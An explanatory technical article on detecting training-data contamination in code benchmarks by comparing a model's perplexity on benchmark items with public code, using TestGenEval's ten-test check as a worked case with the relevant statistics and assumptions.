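# Detecting contamination in code benchmarks by comparing perplexity with common public code

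## Contamination, perplexity and why code needs a point of comparison

A code benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored programming tasks, such as completing a function, repairing a bug or writing a unit test. Developers of large language models use benchmarks to compare models, on the assumption that the tasks are new to them. But language models learn from huge collections of public text and code, which may include the benchmark. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. An item is one unit of the benchmark's code, such as a test, a solution or a patched file.

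Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. One easy way is to measure the model's perplexity, or how hard it finds a text to predict, on the benchmark's code and on ordinary public code of similar length. The public code is needed because the benchmark's perplexity means very little on its own. *TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) used this check to argue that its benchmark of unit tests was probably clean, since ten tests had a perplexity of 2.0, compared with 1.6 for common GitHub code.

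### How benchmark code reaches training data

The most obvious cause of contamination is that a benchmark and a model's training data come from the same source. SWE-bench, a widely used test of bug fixing, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories, which store each project's code and its history. Each task pairs a resolved GitHub issue, usually a bug report, with the change that fixed it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many model providers train on these repositories. Jain and colleagues built TestGenEval from SWE-bench, so its 1,210 pairs of code and test files have the same risk of contamination.

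People also copy the benchmarks themselves. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched public GitHub for the prompts of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, often as exact duplicates. Filters catch only some of these copies, because most look for matching runs of text, and renaming a variable breaks the match without changing what the program does. Contamination can also happen less directly, when developers train on exercises that other models wrote, some of which closely resemble benchmark problems. When Matton and colleagues added one such synthetic collection to a model's fine-tuning data, its HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its score on a benchmark they had newly written did not change. They could not tell whether the collection contained leaked problems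 or merely covered the same narrow kind of exercise.

Contamination rates vary too widely between benchmarks to assume a rate for a new one. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the public training data of StarCoder, an open code model. An automatic search found possible near-duplicates, and experienced developers then checked each pair manually. On average, they confirmed leakage for 4.8% of items in Python benchmarks, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++. Leakage was 100% for QuixBugs, a small set of buggy algorithms, because the training data included a copy of the whole benchmark. It was 55.7% for BigCloneBench, which shares a source project with the training data, 10.8% for APPS, whose problems circulate in repositories of LeetCode solutions, and 10.6% for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

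### Present, memorised, helpful

"The model trained on the benchmark" can mean several things. Suppose a task asks for a fix to a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The training data may include other files from the Django repository but not the one with the bug. They may include that file, perhaps in a later version that already has the fix. They may also include the task text (the bug report), either alone or paired with its solution, as in a copy of the benchmark. Exposure to the repository alone is not contamination under the definition above, since the item is missing, but it still makes the item easier to predict.

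*Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between a task's input and its output, and adds the case where a model trains on both without any link between them. The paper's example is unit tests, which are normally in separate files from the code they test. This unlinked case is probably the usual one for a benchmark like TestGenEval. The perplexity of a test file can be evidence of whether the model trained on that file, but it cannot show whether the matching source code appeared next to it in the training data.

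A benchmark's presence in the training data does not show that the model memorised it. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) follows earlier work in treating a sequence as memorised when the model's perplexity on it is considerably lower than usual. Other researchers test whether the model can reproduce the text. Under either test, text the model saw only once may show little sign of memorisation. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao et al., 2026) fine-tuned a code model on benchmark samples and then asked it for two of the solutions. The model got one right but still produced incorrect code for the other. A model's failure to recall solutions is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated. *SWE Atlas* (2026) acknowledges this limit after comparing agents' passing patches with the original ones and finding no sign of verbatim copying.

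Recall can also be partial. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts revealed SWE-bench Verified bug reports piece by piece to several models that had no access to the repository, and noted any correct details the models added. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, though this includes cases where the model only named the affected file or function. Recall of the actual patch or tests came to more than 18%. Both figures are consistent with the 10.6% that Zhou and colleagues found, since they searched a different model's training data for near-duplicates, and a model can learn where a bug is from training on the repository alone.

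Exposure to benchmark problems does not necessarily raise a model's score. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimate the gain by subtracting a model's score on the clean part of a benchmark from its score on the whole. They flagged up to about half the items in COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, but found no meaningful gain. For HumanEval, the estimated gain was 18% for the largest Llama 1 model. On APPS, Zhou and colleagues found that StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of leaked problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found that models did better on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, where the training data contained similar solutions. This was true whatever the difficulty or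 length of the problem, which suggests that the better results are not just due to easy problems being copied more widely.

The evidence conflicts on which kind of exposure matters. Yang and colleagues found that only paired exposure raised large models' scores, by about 13% on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. However, their experiments used short functions and models that answered in one go. Chen and colleagues studied agents working through whole repositories. When they disguised the repositories by renaming, reordering and rewriting code without changing its behaviour, success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower success rates on tasks newer than the models, so added difficulty alone does not seem to explain the drop. OpenAI describes a similar case, in which GPT-5.2 handled a Django task whose tests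 required a parameter that the task text never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning linked that parameter to a particular Django release. Familiarity with a project can evidently help on this sort of task even when the model has not seen the solution.

### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called the tokenizer does the cutting. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To score an existing text, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and repeats this for the whole text. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text of n tokens is the average of minus the natural logarithm of those probabilities:

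NLL = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token, the bar means "given the tokens before it", and the sum runs over all n tokens. Perplexity undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = e^NLL

For example, a tokenizer might split the line `return total / count`, including the line break at the end, into five tokens. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability | −ln p | −log₂ p |
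|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| `total` | 0.40 | 0.916 | 1.322 |
| `/` | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| `count` | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.322 |
| line break | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.152 |
| Sum | | 3.324 | 4.796 |
| Average | | 0.665 | 0.959 |

The NLL is 0.665, so the perplexity is e^0.665, or about 1.94. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Perfect prediction would give an NLL of 0 and a perplexity of 1. In a text this short, a single token can change the perplexity considerably. If the model had given the division sign a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.25, the perplexity would have been 1.49.

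The last column matters because papers use both natural and base-2 logarithms. Dividing a natural-log figure by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits, so 0.665 becomes 0.959 bits per token. The perplexity is the same either way, since 2^0.959 is also 1.94. Readers can misinterpret a result when a paper prints the logarithm but calls it perplexity. Li does this openly, reporting base-2 log-perplexity for easier comparison. A value of 1 on that scale is a perplexity of 2, but a reader who took it for a natural-log figure would get 2.72.

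### Why the tokenizer matters

Perplexity is based on a per-token average, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a second model gives the line above the same total probability, 0.036, but its tokenizer splits the line into eight tokens. Averaging the total of 3.324 over eight tokens lowers the NLL to 0.416 and the perplexity to 1.52. The second model has a lower perplexity only because the total is divided by more tokens, even though it predicts the line no better than the first.

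A common remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which no tokenizer can alter. The conversion in *Byte Language Models* (2026) is:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (NLL ÷ ln 2)

The example line has 21 bytes, so both models score 4.796 ÷ 21, or 0.23 bits per byte. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also gives perplexity per word and perplexity per byte as alternatives that work the same way. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit text from many sources, is stricter. It recommends using one vocabulary throughout where possible, and bits per byte otherwise.

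That caution seems right. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested bits per byte on untrained models, which have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A neutral measure would give them all the same score. But a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte and more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. Two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text before any training. Bits per byte therefore removes the crude error in the eight-token example but does not make models with different tokenizers fully comparable. The contamination check largely avoids this problem because it runs the benchmark and the comparison code through the same model. The problem returns when someone compares perplexities from different papers.

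### The naturalness of software

If low perplexity were rare outside the training data, a single low figure would be telling. For code it is not rare at all. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that although programming languages allow endless variety, the programs people really write are mostly simple and repetitive, so that a statistical model can predict them. They tested this long before today's language models, with n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens elsewhere. For each of ten Java projects they fitted a model to 90% of the lines and measured it on the remaining 10%, over ten random splits. English text, under the same procedure, needed about 8 bits per token at best. Java needed far less, in some cases under 2. In terms of perplexity that is roughly 256 against 4, on lines held out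 from the model. (Their tokens were whole words and symbols, so the figures do not carry over to modern models.)

Syntax is only part of the reason code is more predictable than English, since required brackets and semicolons are easy to guess. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018), code was more predictable than English across many programming languages, and Java remained more repetitive than English even after grammar was accounted for in several ways. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the usual gap between Java and English at 3 to 4 bits, which makes code 8 to 16 times more predictable.

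In a second experiment, more relevant to benchmarks, Hindle and colleagues fitted a model to one Java project and tested it on the other nine. Held-out lines from the same project were always easier to predict than code from elsewhere, because each project has its own names and habits. A later version of *On the Naturalness of Software* reports the same pattern for kinds of application: 3 to 4.5 bits within a domain such as mail or graphics software, and 5 to 5.5 bits across domains. Some held-out lines must have closely resembled lines in the other 90%, which arguably made the test generous, but real benchmarks have the same overlap. A new test file in a project like Django repeats the imports, fixtures and assertions of hundreds of older test files, so a model trained on those will predict much of the new file without having seen it.

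Low perplexity on benchmark code therefore has at least two ordinary explanations: the model has seen the item before, or the code is repetitive. Perplexity alone cannot distinguish between them. Li writes that even for English, computing a benchmark's perplexity alone "tells us nothing". A perplexity of 2.0 might be high for a routine test file and low for an intricate parser, so interpreting it requires the same model's perplexity on other, similar code.

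## How the check is carried out

### Li's two baselines

Li developed a version of the check for English benchmarks that measures a model's perplexity on the benchmark and on two baselines. The memorised baseline is text that the model very probably trained on, and the clean baseline is text from after the model's release. Li concludes that the model has memorised much of the benchmark if the benchmark's perplexity is nearer to that of the memorised baseline, and little or nothing if it is nearer to that of the clean one.

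Each benchmark item first goes into a fixed template, which turns a reading exercise, for example, into one continuous text with a title, passage, question and answer. Li then computes each item's negative log-likelihood (NLL), using base-2 logarithms, and averages over all items to get the benchmark's score. Li scores each baseline the same way.

The baselines have to resemble the benchmark in source, format and length. QuAC, BoolQ and SQuAD, three reading-comprehension benchmarks, take their passages from Wikipedia, so Li took the baselines from there too. Li tested GPT-3 and the versions of LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The memorised baseline came from the periods of Wikipedia that the models' developers reported using, which were 2016 to 2019 for GPT-3 and mid-2022 for LLaMA. The clean baseline consisted of articles from June and July 2023. Li scored only the passages, because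 he found no fresh questions and answers to compare with the benchmarks' own, and cut the baseline texts to 107 words, the average passage length. For XSum, a summarisation benchmark that uses BBC news, the baselines were BBC articles of 358 words.

All four models showed memorisation on the reading benchmarks, though the smallest showed less. They also showed it on XSum, where LLaMA-30B had even lower perplexity on the benchmark than on the memorised baseline. This can happen because Li chose the baseline's BBC articles from the right years without knowing whether LLaMA had trained on them. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Li scored a few of the source quizzes, dated 2017 to 2023, and found no trend over time. Li saw no significant contamination risk for those quizzes, most of which were PDF files that may never have entered the training data.

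The rule assumes that models predict text from their training data better than new text of the same kind. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) tested this in *LatestEval* by comparing perplexity on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia text that developers often train on, with perplexity on Wikipedia text from after April 2023, when all the models they tested had already been released. Perplexity was much lower on Wikitext.

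But a recent date does not guarantee new text. To illustrate the two baselines, Li prints the opening of Wikipedia's article on Kanye West from December 2019 and from September 2023. The later version repeats several phrases almost word for word, and a model trained on the 2019 version would assign those phrases low perplexity. Repositories have the same problem, since a new release of a project consists largely of old code. Li also sets no minimum difference between the baselines, so the rule produces a result even when they are nearly equal.

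### Reference problems written for the purpose

When no fresh text of the right kind exists, researchers can have some written. In *Skywork*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with official training and test splits. They had GPT-4 write a reference set in the same style, then measured the loss (here, the NLL) of 14 models on all three sets, scoring each question together with its answer.

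The perplexity gap is a model's loss (negative log-likelihood, or NLL) on the benchmark's test split minus its loss on the reference set. A positive gap means that the benchmark is harder to predict. A model that has seen neither set should have a gap near zero, and 12 of the 14 models had gaps between −0.06 and +0.05. Qwen-14B had a gap of −0.11. The outlier was Aquila2-34B, with a loss of 0.78 on the test split and 1.29 on the reference set, a gap of −0.51. Wei and colleagues treat a strongly negative gap as a sign of possible leakage, but they say only that this case deserves further study. They also compared losses on the test and training splits. Qwen-14B had a loss of 1.03 on the test split and 0.42 on the training split, which suggests that its developers trained it on the training split or on something very similar.

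The size of the gap also depends on the software. OpenCompass' *Data Contamination Assessment* documents a ready-made version of this test that uses the same GPT-4 problems. Its sample output implies gaps of −0.19 for Aquila2-34B and +0.13 for Qwen-7B, where Wei and colleagues found −0.51 and −0.03. The documentation does not explain the differences, which could come from how each program formats the problems. It labels the figures as perplexities, but they must be logarithms, since some are below 1. Its rule is that a test set may have leaked if its figure is "significantly lower" than the reference, but it gives no threshold.

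A single reference set might also be unusually easy or hard. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, therefore used three reference sets for each split of GSM8K. One of their measures was 5-gram accuracy, the share of five-token runs that a model reproduces exactly from the preceding context. Qwen-14B reproduced 21.8%, 22.1% and 21.2% of the runs in the three references for the test split, and 25.6% in the test split itself. The references differ by less than one percentage point, so the choice of reference set cannot account for the four-point difference. On the training split, the model reproduced 48.2% of the runs, compared with about 24% in that split's references.

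### The check in TestGenEval

For a code benchmark, the baselines come from public repositories and are called "comparison code". Seen comparison code is code that the model very probably trained on, and it corresponds to Li's memorised baseline. Fresh comparison code corresponds to the clean baseline and was published after the model's developers had finished collecting training data.

Jain and colleagues applied the check to TestGenEval in a short paragraph on the benchmark's limitations. They picked ten tests at random from the benchmark, which draws on 11 of the SWE-bench repositories, including Django, the plotting library Matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They measured the perplexity of these tests with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and used the same model to measure GitHub code of similar length that they describe as "common frequent, and non recent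 code". The perplexity was 2.0 for the tests and 1.6 for the GitHub code. They concluded from this that contamination was unlikely, and cited the low scores of all the models as further support.

The perplexity gap is ln 2.0 − ln 1.6 = 0.693 − 0.470 ≈ 0.22 nats (the unit of NLL with natural logarithms). The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token was about 50% in the benchmark tests and 62.5% in the GitHub code.

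Jain and colleagues do not report how many pieces of GitHub code they used, where these came from, how they decided that code was common, how closely they matched the lengths, or how much perplexity varied within either group. It is also unclear whether they scored single test functions or whole test files. TestGenEval has 68,647 tests in 1,210 file pairs, about 57 per pair, so a test in this count is a single function. But if they scored whole files, many of the items had more than 10,000 tokens. The only version of Llama 3.1 8B in their list of models is Instruct, which Meta tuned to follow instructions, so they may have used that one for the check.

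The released code does not settle these questions. The README from Jain and colleagues explains how to build the benchmark, run models on it and recreate it from SWE-bench, but it does not mention perplexity or contamination. Their project website has no further details. Other researchers could run a similar check, but they could not reproduce this one exactly.

Old and common GitHub code serves as the seen code, so the check has Li's memorised baseline but not the clean one. Li's rule can't be applied without the clean baseline's perplexity, which nobody measured. Suppose fresh test code from similar projects had a perplexity of 2.5. The benchmark's 2.0 would then be exactly halfway between the seen code's 1.6 and the fresh code's 2.5 on the log scale, with a gap of about 0.22 on each side. If the fresh code scored below 2.5, the benchmark would be closer to the clean baseline, and Li's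 rule would indicate little memorisation. If it scored above 2.5, the same ten tests would count as memorised. Jain and colleagues instead rely on whether the benchmark's perplexity is above or below that of seen code, which requires its own assumptions.

### Checks without repository code

Papers on some later code benchmarks compare them with other benchmarks instead of repository code. *CodeMMLU* (2024), which introduces a multiple-choice benchmark about understanding code, does this for several families of models, using both perplexity and n-gram accuracy. Such a comparison can rank benchmarks by predictability, but all of them may be contaminated. The two measures can also disagree. In *CodeReviewQA* (2025), which covers code review, perplexity was far lower on an older benchmark than on a newer one, which suggests that models had trained on the older one. But n-gram accuracy was also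 lower on the older benchmark, and training on it would be expected to raise that accuracy.

Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, judged contamination mainly by the level of perplexity. In their benchmark, models write unit tests in five programming languages. They extracted all existing test functions from the benchmark's repositories and scored them with two code models, Yi-Coder-9B and Codestral-22B. Perplexity ranged from 3.5 for Go to 32.7 for Ruby, which they took as evidence of a low risk of leakage.

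For reference, they also scored three older benchmarks, including TestGenEval, which had a perplexity of 5.44 with Yi-Coder and 6.92 with Codestral. Jain and colleagues reported 2.0. Even the smaller difference, between 2.0 and 5.44, is 1.0 nat, more than four times the gap on which Jain and colleagues based their conclusion. This difference is not evidence about contamination, because the two measurements used different models and tokenizers. They may also have scored different units of code, and a function on its own gives a model less context than a whole file.

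### The procedure step by step

A version that other researchers could repeat would go as follows.

1. **Choose a model whose token probabilities are readable.** The calculation needs the probability of every token in a text that the researcher supplies. Models with downloadable weights provide this, but a service that returns only generated text does not. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is preferable to an instruction-tuned version, because the tuning changes the probabilities. The result applies only to the model that did the scoring.

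2. **Sample the benchmark items.** Decide first whether an item is a function or a file, then draw items at random, preferably from every repository. Django, the algebra library SymPy and scikit-learn supply 882 of TestGenEval's 1,210 file pairs, so a simple random sample of ten may contain little else.

3. **Select the comparison code.** Use seen code, fresh code or, following Li, both. It should be in the same language and of the same kind, so that test files are compared with test files. Record the repository, version and path of each file.

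4. **Match the lengths.** Choose comparison code with about as many tokens as the benchmark items, counting with the tokenizer of the model that will do the scoring.

5. **Score every text in the same way.** If a file is longer than the model's context window, the most text it can process at once, divide it into overlapping chunks. The first token has nothing before it, so either leave it out or put the model's start-of-text marker in front, and do the same for both groups.

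6. **Average the results.** Compute the NLL of each item, then the mean NLL of each group.

7. **Compare the groups.** Subtract the comparison NLL from the benchmark NLL to get the perplexity gap, and report it with a margin of error.

The averaging method used in step 6 can change the result. Suppose two files have NLLs of 0.4 and 1.2. Their mean is 0.8, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.23. Converting each file to a perplexity before averaging gives 2.41, because a file with a high NLL raises the average more on that scale. Pooling all the tokens instead gives long files more weight. Li averages the logarithms item by item. Jain and colleagues do not say which method they used.

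### Why length matters

The first tokens of a file are hard for a model to predict because the preceding text does not yet show which libraries the code imports, how the author names things or what the file is for. Later tokens are easier because they often repeat earlier names and patterns. A short text consists mostly of these early tokens, so its average NLL is higher.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the first 50 tokens of every file have an average NLL of 2.0 and all later tokens an average of 0.6.

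| Length in tokens | NLL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.30 | 3.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.84 |

Although the files are equally predictable at any given position, the shortest and the middle one differ by 0.63 nats, nearly three times the gap in TestGenEval. The gap between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens is only 0.06 nats. Length matching therefore matters most when the items are short, as they would be if Jain and colleagues scored single functions.

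Matching only the average length can produce a false gap in NLL. Suppose half the benchmark items have 50 tokens and half have 350, while every piece of comparison code has 200. Both groups average 200 tokens. With the figures above, the short items have an NLL of 2.0 and the long ones 0.8, for a mean of 1.4, while the comparison code has an NLL of 0.95. The difference in lengths alone produces this gap of 0.45 nats. Pairing each item with comparison code of the same length avoids the problem. If suitable code is scarce, one can cut the longer text in each pair to the length of the shorter one, keeping its beginning.

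Files longer than the context window cause a related problem. Cutting a file into separate chunks makes the model start each one without the preceding code, so the first tokens of every chunk are hard to predict again. In the invented example, each extra start adds 50 × 1.4, or 70 nats, to the file's total NLL. Cutting a 10,000-token file into 512-token chunks creates 19 extra starts, which raise its mean NLL by 0.13 nats per token. Chunks of 4,096 tokens create two extra starts and raise it by only 0.014.

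Overlapping chunks remove most of this error. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the first chunk covers tokens 1 to 4,096, and all of them count towards the average. The second covers tokens 2,049 to 6,144, but only those from 4,097 onwards count, and the rest provide context. Each later chunk moves forward by another 2,048 tokens, so every token counts once, and every token after the first chunk has at least 2,048 others before it. This takes more computation because the model processes much of the file twice. Many current models have windows long enough to process a 10,000-token test file without chunks.

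### How many items are enough

Ten tests are a small sample, and another ten would have had a somewhat different perplexity. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the item NLLs in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. Jain and colleagues report neither standard deviation, so any calculation has to assume values for them. Suppose both are 0.3 and the comparison group also had ten items. The standard error is then √(0.09/10 + 0.09/10), or 0.13. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from −0.04 to 0.49. This interval includes zero, so under these assumptions the gap could be due to which items happened to be sampled, and the ten tests might be no harder to predict than the GitHub code.

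Different assumptions can reverse this conclusion. With ten items in each group, the interval excludes zero if the standard deviation is below about 0.25. The comparison group may also have been much larger, since GitHub code is plentiful. If it was large enough to contribute almost no error, a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a standard error of 0.095 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.41, which just excludes zero. Rounding also adds uncertainty. A reported 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and 1.6 anything from 1.55 to 1.65, so the measured gap could have been anywhere from 0.17 to 0.28.

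With the same standard deviation of 0.3, a larger sample of about 70 items in each group would narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.1, and a gap of 0.22 would then be clearly above zero. But the formula assumes that the items are independent, and tests from one project share imports, helper functions and style. Seventy tests from 11 repositories therefore carry less information than 70 from unrelated projects, so the true margin would be wider. One way to allow for this is to recompute the gap many times on random selections of whole repositories, instead of individual tests, and see how much it varies.

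## What must be true for a gap to mean anything

A larger sample would make the estimate of a perplexity gap more precise but wouldn't show what caused the gap. The gap is a difference in predictability, which Jain and colleagues interpreted as a difference in exposure. This interpretation requires two assumptions that they don't state. The first is that the benchmark tests and the GitHub code would be equally predictable to a model trained on neither. The second is that training on the GitHub code lowered that code's NLL by about the size of the gap.

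### Predictability with and without exposure

An item's NLL depends on how predictable the code is anyway and on how much the model gained from training on it:

NLL = U − E

U is the NLL the model would have if it had been trained on the same data without the item and its close copies. E is the reduction in NLL from having seen them, and it is zero for an unseen item. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) calls the same quantity, not divided by length, counterfactual memorisation.

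Only the NLL is observable. Finding U for an item in the training data would require retraining the model without that item, which is too expensive for a large model and impossible for outsiders who lack the data. Without U, nobody can say how often a model would have a low loss on a text it hadn't trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a low loss on an arbitrary text can never prove that a production model trained on it.

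In their example, a model trained on reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter, but never on the books, would still predict the published text more easily than a version with the hero renamed. Familiarity with a software project likewise lowers U for a test the model was never trained on, while E stays at zero.

Averaged over the benchmark and the comparison code, the perplexity gap is:

gap = (U_bench − U_comp) − (E_bench − E_comp)

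The quantity of interest is E_bench, so it helps to rearrange:

E_bench = E_comp + (U_bench − U_comp) − gap

TestGenEval's gap is 0.223 nats. Even if U is the same for both groups, E_bench is zero only if E_comp, the amount by which training lowered the NLL of the common GitHub code, is also 0.223. If E_comp were 0.5, E_bench would be 0.277 and the benchmark would be contaminated.

### Two histories behind the same figures

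The values of U and E below are invented, but both histories give exactly the perplexities that Jain and colleagues reported.

| History | Code | U | E | NLL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean benchmark | Benchmark tests | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 2.0 |
| Clean benchmark | GitHub code | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.470 | 1.6 |
| Contaminated benchmark | Benchmark tests | 1.000 | 0.307 | 0.693 | 2.0 |
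| Contaminated benchmark | GitHub code | 0.550 | 0.080 | 0.470 | 1.6 |

In the clean history, the two groups are equally hard and the model has seen only the GitHub code. In the contaminated history, the model has seen both, but the tests are harder to begin with. They would have had a perplexity of 2.72 if the model had not seen them, against 1.73 for the GitHub code. Exposure also lowered the NLL of the tests more, which is plausible because NLL cannot fall below zero, so code that is already easy to predict has less room to improve.

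Distinguishing these histories requires evidence about U, such as the perplexity of similar tests that the model cannot have seen. No amount of extra sampling would provide that evidence.

### What positive and negative gaps can mean

What a gap means also depends on whether the comparison code is seen or fresh. In the table, E is at least zero, on the assumption that training on a text never makes it harder to predict.

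| Gap | Comparison code | Meaning if U is equal | Explanation if U differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Seen | Exposure helped the comparison code more. The benchmark may be unseen, or the model may have seen it less often. | The benchmark code is harder, whether or not the model has seen it. |
| Negative | Seen | Exposure helped the benchmark more, so it is contaminated. | The benchmark code is simpler. |
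| Positive | Fresh | Impossible, apart from sampling error. | The benchmark code is harder and may still be contaminated. |
| Negative | Fresh | The benchmark is contaminated. | The benchmark code is simpler, or closer to projects the model knows. |

A positive gap does not rule out contamination in either case. The best evidence for a clean benchmark would be a gap near zero between the benchmark and fresh code known to be equally hard.

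TestGenEval chose common code that the model had seen as its comparison, and found a positive gap. Using common code makes the result harder to interpret, because code the model has seen can still be less predictable than very common code. Suppose a function has an NLL of 0.80 if the model has never seen it, 0.75 if it has seen it once and 0.30 if it has seen it thousands of times. Compared with equally hard code that the model has seen thousands of times, the function has a gap of 0.50 if unseen and 0.45 if seen once. Both gaps are large and positive, and a small sample would not be enough to tell them apart.

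The size of E also depends on the model. Lesci and colleagues studied the Pythia models, whose training data are public, and found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. It also varied with the learning rate and with when the text appeared in training. A small E in Llama 3.1 8B would therefore not imply a small E in the 405-billion-parameter version, which Jain and colleagues also evaluated.

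### How much the result should change one's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a benchmark is contaminated and then measures a positive gap like TestGenEval's. Suppose also that such a gap appears in 80% of clean benchmarks and 60% of contaminated ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Among 100 clean and 100 contaminated benchmarks, 80 clean and 60 contaminated would show the gap. The probability of contamination is then 60 ÷ 140, or 43%, only slightly below the original 50%.

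The gap would be strong evidence against contamination only if it were rare among contaminated benchmarks. To lower the probability of contamination from 50% to 5%, it would have to be 19 times as common among clean benchmarks, for example 95% against 5%. That is unlikely when the comparison is with very common code, because most other code will look less predictable whether or not the model has seen it. The result also depends on the starting probability. Many providers train on the repositories behind SWE-bench, so someone might reasonably start at 90% for TestGenEval. With the earlier invented rates, which make the gap about a third more common among clean benchmarks, it would reduce this only to 87%.

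Jain and colleagues also cite the models' low scores. Tests written by GPT-4o, the best model, covered 35.2% of the code on average, and those written by Llama 3.1 8B covered 14.1%. The benchmark's human-written tests have a median coverage of 60.4%, so the models were clearly not reproducing them wholesale. But models often cannot write out files they trained on, so low scores are likely whether or not they trained on these tests.

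A small sample can also miss real contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items needed to detect contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate:

items ≈ (2.49 ÷ (α × e))²

Here α is the share of items the model has seen, and e is the average effect of exposure divided by the standard deviation among clean items. With ten items and the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed earlier, exposure would have to lower the NLL by about 0.24 nats to be detected if the model had seen every item, and by 0.47 if it had seen half. The formula also assumes that the average for clean code is known exactly, and it overstates the chance of detection in small samples. Shihab and colleagues tested it in nine settings, and tests with the recommended sample size detected contamination between 1% and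 74% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

### A survey of detection assumptions

The gap check belongs to a large family of methods with similar weaknesses. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight underlying assumptions. Three concern probabilities:

- Seen texts have higher probabilities than unseen ones, and some threshold separates them.
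- A seen text is much more probable than a slightly altered version that the model has not seen.
- A seen text is much more probable under the model than under another model that has not seen it.

The gap check relies on the threshold assumption and uses the perplexity of the comparison code as the threshold. Fu and colleagues classify Li's method as relying on the same assumption. The other five assumptions concern what a model generates or answers, for example that it can complete word for word a text it has seen.

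Fu and colleagues tested three of the eight: the threshold, word-for-word memorisation, and the idea that a model predicts the next token with more certainty after a beginning it has seen. They took 1,000 items from a dataset's training split and up to 1,000 from its test or validation split. U should have been about equal for the two samples, since both came from the same dataset. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random seen item above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

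These are some of their results for perplexity over the first 200 tokens:

| Model | Text | Mean perplexity, seen | Mean perplexity, unseen | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | GitHub code | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.508 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Python code | 6.7 | 6.8 | 0.508 |
| BioMistral-NLU-7B | A medical dataset used in fine-tuning | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.994 |

Perplexity was almost useless on the two sets of code from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and the other detectors did no better. For Pythia-6.9B, the detectors' average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 for each of nine kinds of text. Detection sometimes worked very well for fine-tuning, which uses far less data, but the results varied greatly between datasets.

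The GitHub result is also evidence about E_comp. The difference between perplexities of 2.8 and 2.9 is about 0.035 nats, much smaller than TestGenEval's gap of 0.223. If Llama 3.1 8B gained as little from seeing ordinary GitHub code, exposure would explain only a small part of the gap, and a difference in U would explain most of it. The comparison is rough because the models differ, perplexity varied widely within each group, and very common code may have a larger E than a typical GitHub file.

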